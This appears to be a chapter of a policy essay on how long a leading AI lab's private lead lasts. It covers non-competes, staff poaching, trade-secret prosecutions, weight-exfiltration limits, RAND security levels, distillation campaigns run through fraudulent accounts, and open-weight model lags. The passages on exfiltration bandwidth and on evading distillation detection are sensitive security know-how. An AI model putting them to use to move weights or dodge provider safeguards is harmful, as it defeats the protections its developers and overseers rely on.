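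Learning a lab's methods saves a rival much more work, though the rival still needs computers. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design and training settings in a paper but kept the weights and training code private. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, reused those settings because it could not afford to search for its own. It still worked on its code for more than a year, and the model it released in February 2022 was about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

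A rival with stolen weights can start using the model as soon as it has the right software and enough computers. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. Keeping the model private would have prevented that leak, but private use also makes weights more attractive to steal. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that a thief who wants to catch up with the leader has to steal an internal model soon after training, because a released model is already months old.

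A model's weights and its developer's secret methods are becoming harder to separate. Delaney and Acharya mention Gemini for Google, an internal coding assistant trained on Google's proprietary data. A model like this may explain parts of the company's code to whoever runs it. If a company trains its research agents on internal documents, a thief who takes the weights could also get some of its methods.

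### Staff who change employer

Employees can take a method to a competitor without copying a file. American trade secret law forbids them to use or disclose a former employer's secrets, but the employer may struggle to prove that they did. A non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to join a competitor for a set period, is easier to enforce because the employer only has to show where the person now works. California has treated nearly all such agreements as void since 1872. Unlike courts in some other states, its courts also refuse to bar people from jobs on the grounds that they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets.

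The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian had earlier attributed the difference to culture, in that Californian engineers changed jobs often and shared what they knew, while those in Massachusetts tended to stay with one large firm. Gilson thought the law had shaped the culture. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so an engineer there took a legal risk by moving. Californian employers might have liked to restrict their own staff this way but could not, and they benefited from what new recruits had learned elsewhere.

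Later evidence partly supports him. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found in 2006 that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters in other states. Rates were similarly high in other Californian computer clusters, which suggests that state law mattered. But outside the computer industry, Californians did not change employers more often than other Americans, so the law cannot be the whole explanation.

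OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, where they can't rely on non-competes. Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce non-competes if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind kept some departing staff from joining competitors for six months, and some senior researchers for a year, while continuing to pay them. A researcher who waits a year brings the new employer a method that is at least a year old. The wait protects the old employer more if its research is moving quickly. If it is working at double speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, it makes as much progress in that year as it used to make in two.

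Meta, which had fallen behind, took advantage of the absence of such restrictions in 2025 by hiring researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory to develop superintelligence. One recruit, Trapit Bansal, had worked on o1. Another, Shengjia Zhao, had helped develop ChatGPT and GPT-4, and became the laboratory's chief scientist. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

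Large offers don't prove that Meta was paying for secrets, since excellent researchers are valuable even without them. But it would be hard to hire people who had built the leading models without learning something about how they did it. Meta also had plenty of computers, the main thing a new hire's knowledge can't replace.

Withholding a model from customers does not stop employees from leaving and taking what they know with them. A company can limit how much they know by telling each team only what it needs, but this makes it harder for researchers to build on each other's work.

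Departing staff could leak less if AI agents take over more of the research. Competitors such as Meta can't hire an agent away, and the people who supervise agents may understand less of the detail than if they had done the work themselves. Levent Alpöge admitted that he did not yet understand all of the proof he found with Claude. An engineer in the same position might leave knowing little more than that a technique works.

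### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic's redactions suggest that its methods would still be easy to take elsewhere. METR reports that the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks to further progress.

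The full report was about 100 pages long. If passages from it could help a competitor, so could an employee who remembers them. Model weights, by contrast, are useless unless the copy is complete. Anthropic evidently thinks a competitor could benefit from less than its whole code base.

Anthropic may have had other reasons for the redactions. It was about to list on the stock market, and a company loses little by redacting more than it needs to. It also can't be sure what competitors have already worked out, so OpenAI may already know part of what Sam McCandlish considered a roadmap. The redactions are therefore good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its methods, but weaker evidence of how much time a rival would save. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

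### Theft and the courts

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that let thousands of chips work together. He was secretly working with Chinese technology companies at the time. Prosecutors charged him in March 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

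The charges came twenty-two months after the first uploads, and the verdict came almost as long after that. The threat of prison may deter other employees, but a prosecution this slow can't protect a private lead that would have lasted a year. The verdict also doesn't establish how useful the files were, because prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had built a working system from them.

Civil courts can act faster. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied secrets about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. Within weeks a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 a judge dismissed that complaint because it did not allege facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged the taking of secrets or used them. xAI could still file a new complaint. A company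 may therefore be able to delay a former employee quickly but still fail to stop a competitor from benefiting.

Outsiders steal methods too. Delaney and Acharya describe a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, where a hacker accessed internal communications and obtained information about how the company's researchers design models. The hacker had no known ties to a foreign government, and an attacker with a state's resources could presumably have taken more.

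Weights are easier to guard than a training recipe because of their size. A model with two trillion parameters takes up two terabytes if each parameter needs one byte. If a company limits unexplained outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, a thief needs more than three weeks to send the whole file. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in 2025 for this reason. Such limits would not stop somebody who walked out with the weights on a storage device, and they do little to protect a short document describing the training recipe.

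RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers. The first keeps out hobbyists, and the fifth should withstand the most capable attackers in the world. Delaney and Acharya note that Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with the second level. They think the fifth would be too great a burden for any single company, partly because measures such as isolated networks could slow its research.

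A company that tightens security can therefore lose some of the advantage it wants to protect. In the two-company example, the leader works at twice its original speed once it has the model. If security measures cut that to 1.5 times, the capability gap after six months would be 9 months instead of 12, the same gap as if the model had leaked after three months.

### Copying a model from its answers

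Customers can copy a model's abilities without stealing anything, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a legitimate and common method, which companies use to make smaller versions of their own models. The paper also claims that competitors can use distillation to acquire abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently.

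In that February post Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account, which is few enough for many of the accounts to look like those of busy programmers. TechInformed reported that none of the companies had yet responded. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs.

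The dispute grew after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests and trailed only the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. He claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* adds that K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of its answers.

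That is suggestive, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude transcripts on the public web. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The Chinese government also rejected the charge and said the country's AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

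Anthropic published more detailed accusations in September. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot, compared with about 3.4 million in its February disclosure. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as its own, and used them for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Xiaomi of similar practices. It also claimed that SenseTime had trained on Claude transcripts from outside data vendors, which, if true, would mean a rival may not need a Claude account.

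China's commerce ministry had already dismissed such accusations as having no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. Moonshot has also denied developing its models through distillation. Later in September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and attributed a core group of the accounts to people with links to Moonshot. In October, The Information cited anonymous sources in reporting that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data to support the claims, according to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

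The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, but only they can see who used their models. Some large-scale collection probably took place, because Anthropic, OpenAI and several US agencies all describe it. How much it helped is much less certain. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither the agencies' advisory of 8 September nor Anthropic's figures measure how much Chinese AI as a whole depends on the practice. It is also hard to say where misconduct starts, because distillation shades into standard industry practice (Fortune, 2026).

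How long a private lead lasts depends on how well followers can do without access to the leader's model. If K3 came so close to the leading models because Moonshot trained on Claude's answers, a company could lengthen its lead by withholding its next model. Withholding would make little difference if Moonshot got there through its own research, as its defenders claim.

A company can also make distillation harder while continuing to sell. Anthropic claimed that new safeguards had cut distillers' data collection by around 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. But the sources behind the October report said that these defences had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI, whose protections they considered weaker. A company gains less from secrecy if a competitor sells a model that is nearly as good.

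Outsiders can accidentally gain access to an internal model. Delaney and Acharya report that a US government employee leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Someone with that access could collect outputs without obtaining the weights. But such a leak offers far less opportunity for distillation than a public service with millions of customers, so private use still prevents most of it.

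### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anybody can download, trail the best models overall by about four months, based on when each group reaches the same level of measured capability. Distillation, recruitment, published research and independent discovery can all help the followers catch up, so the estimate does not show how long rediscovery alone would take.

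OpenAI's lead with its reasoning model o1 lasted about four months. OpenAI released a preview in September 2024 and said it had used reinforcement learning to make the model reason at length before answering, but it hid the full reasoning from customers. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with open weights, and published its method. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. During peer review of their paper for *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its base model had trained on web pages that may have contained some AI-generated text. If their account is right, a capable team needed only a public demonstration and a rough description to work out the rest of the method.

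The four months in this example began when customers got o1, but OpenAI's researchers had the method earlier. Epoch's estimate likewise depends on models that outsiders can test. The lag behind an unreleased model is longer than the lag behind a released one, but outsiders don't know by how much. Anthropic finished training Model 3 between six and 14 weeks before it released what is probably a variant of that model. If an open-weight model matched the released version four months later, it would arrive five and a half to seven months after training ended. Employees may have used earlier versions even before then.

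The same calculation can't be done for Model 4, which had no release date when The Indian Express reported on it. If Anthropic never releases it, the public record will not show when anyone caught up.

However, the closest competitors are OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, not open-weight developers. All three keep the weights of their best models private, and in November 2026 they released new flagship models within ten days of each other. Each may need less than four months to match what another sells. To estimate one private model's calendar lead over another, a forecaster has to compare internal dates, but no company can see its competitors' dates.

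These lags are shorter than the industrial record suggests, since the firms Mansfield studied needed about a year just to learn the details of a rival's product. AI companies may leak more, or they may learn less from one another and be working towards the same results independently, and the open-weight figures don't show which.

### Fewer discoverers with more equipment

Tartaglia needed only time and paper to rediscover del Ferro's formula. An AI company with the right idea still has to test it and then train a model with it. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a leading training run at close to $1 billion in 2025. American export controls also make the necessary hardware harder for Chinese companies to get.

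OpenAI's GPT-3 shows how long the need for computing power can hold back groups with fewer resources. Its method was largely public from May 2020, but Meta took two years to offer researchers a model of the same size, OPT-175B. In the meantime, Google and DeepMind each trained larger models for their own use. The need for computing power therefore slowed the technology's spread to the public but gave OpenAI little protection from its best-equipped competitors.

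A few strong rivals can threaten a lead as much as many weak ones. Suppose 100 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of making the same discovery in a given month. The chance that none of them makes it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With five researchers who each have a 20% chance, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the lead is slightly less likely to survive the month.

This calculation assumes that AI companies work independently, which is doubtful because they hire from the same pool and read the same papers. An idea may stay private for much longer than calculated if all five believe it is hopeless, and several may reach the next result almost together if they are all following the same trend.

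Computing power also limits what a rival can do with a leak. The White House accused Moonshot of having access to restricted Nvidia chips, some of them in Thailand, so even the White House does not present distillation as a substitute for hardware in building K3. After the launch, Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new users because it lacked the computers to serve them. A company in that position could steal a research model and still be unable to run thousands of copies of it. Google or OpenAI could do so immediately, so a leak to a well-equipped competitor would hurt the leader much more than a leak to a small one.

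### If a few months are enough

Someone who expects AI research to accelerate sharply can accept all this evidence. If progress becomes fast enough, the leader may need only a few months, even if staff, thieves or competitors would have ended the lead within a year.

Leaks that depend on people become less useful as research speeds up, because a year of paid notice still lasts a year and a new recruit still needs time to settle in. If a method takes 12 months to reach a rival while the leader works at ten times the old speed, it arrives ten years out of date, measured at the old rate of progress. Kokotajlo similarly argued that spying would not accelerate as much as research.

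Other leaks could speed up. A rival can use a slightly older model to turn a hint into working code, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were good at engineering even though they chose their experiments badly. A company that would once have needed an experienced recruit to copy a technique may soon need only the news that it works and a rough idea of how. Competitors will also rediscover techniques faster if they have research models of their own.

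The reply is weak at the speeds of 2026. If AI makes the leader's research 1.8 times as fast, six months of work produce less than 11 months of progress at the old speed, and the leading competitors are using AI as well. The reply is much stronger at higher speeds. Suppose AI makes the leader 20 times as fast and its closest rival 15 times as fast. The rival's own model is nearly as useful, but in six months the rival still falls behind by another two and a half years of progress at the old speed. A leak would have to reach the rival within weeks to prevent that.
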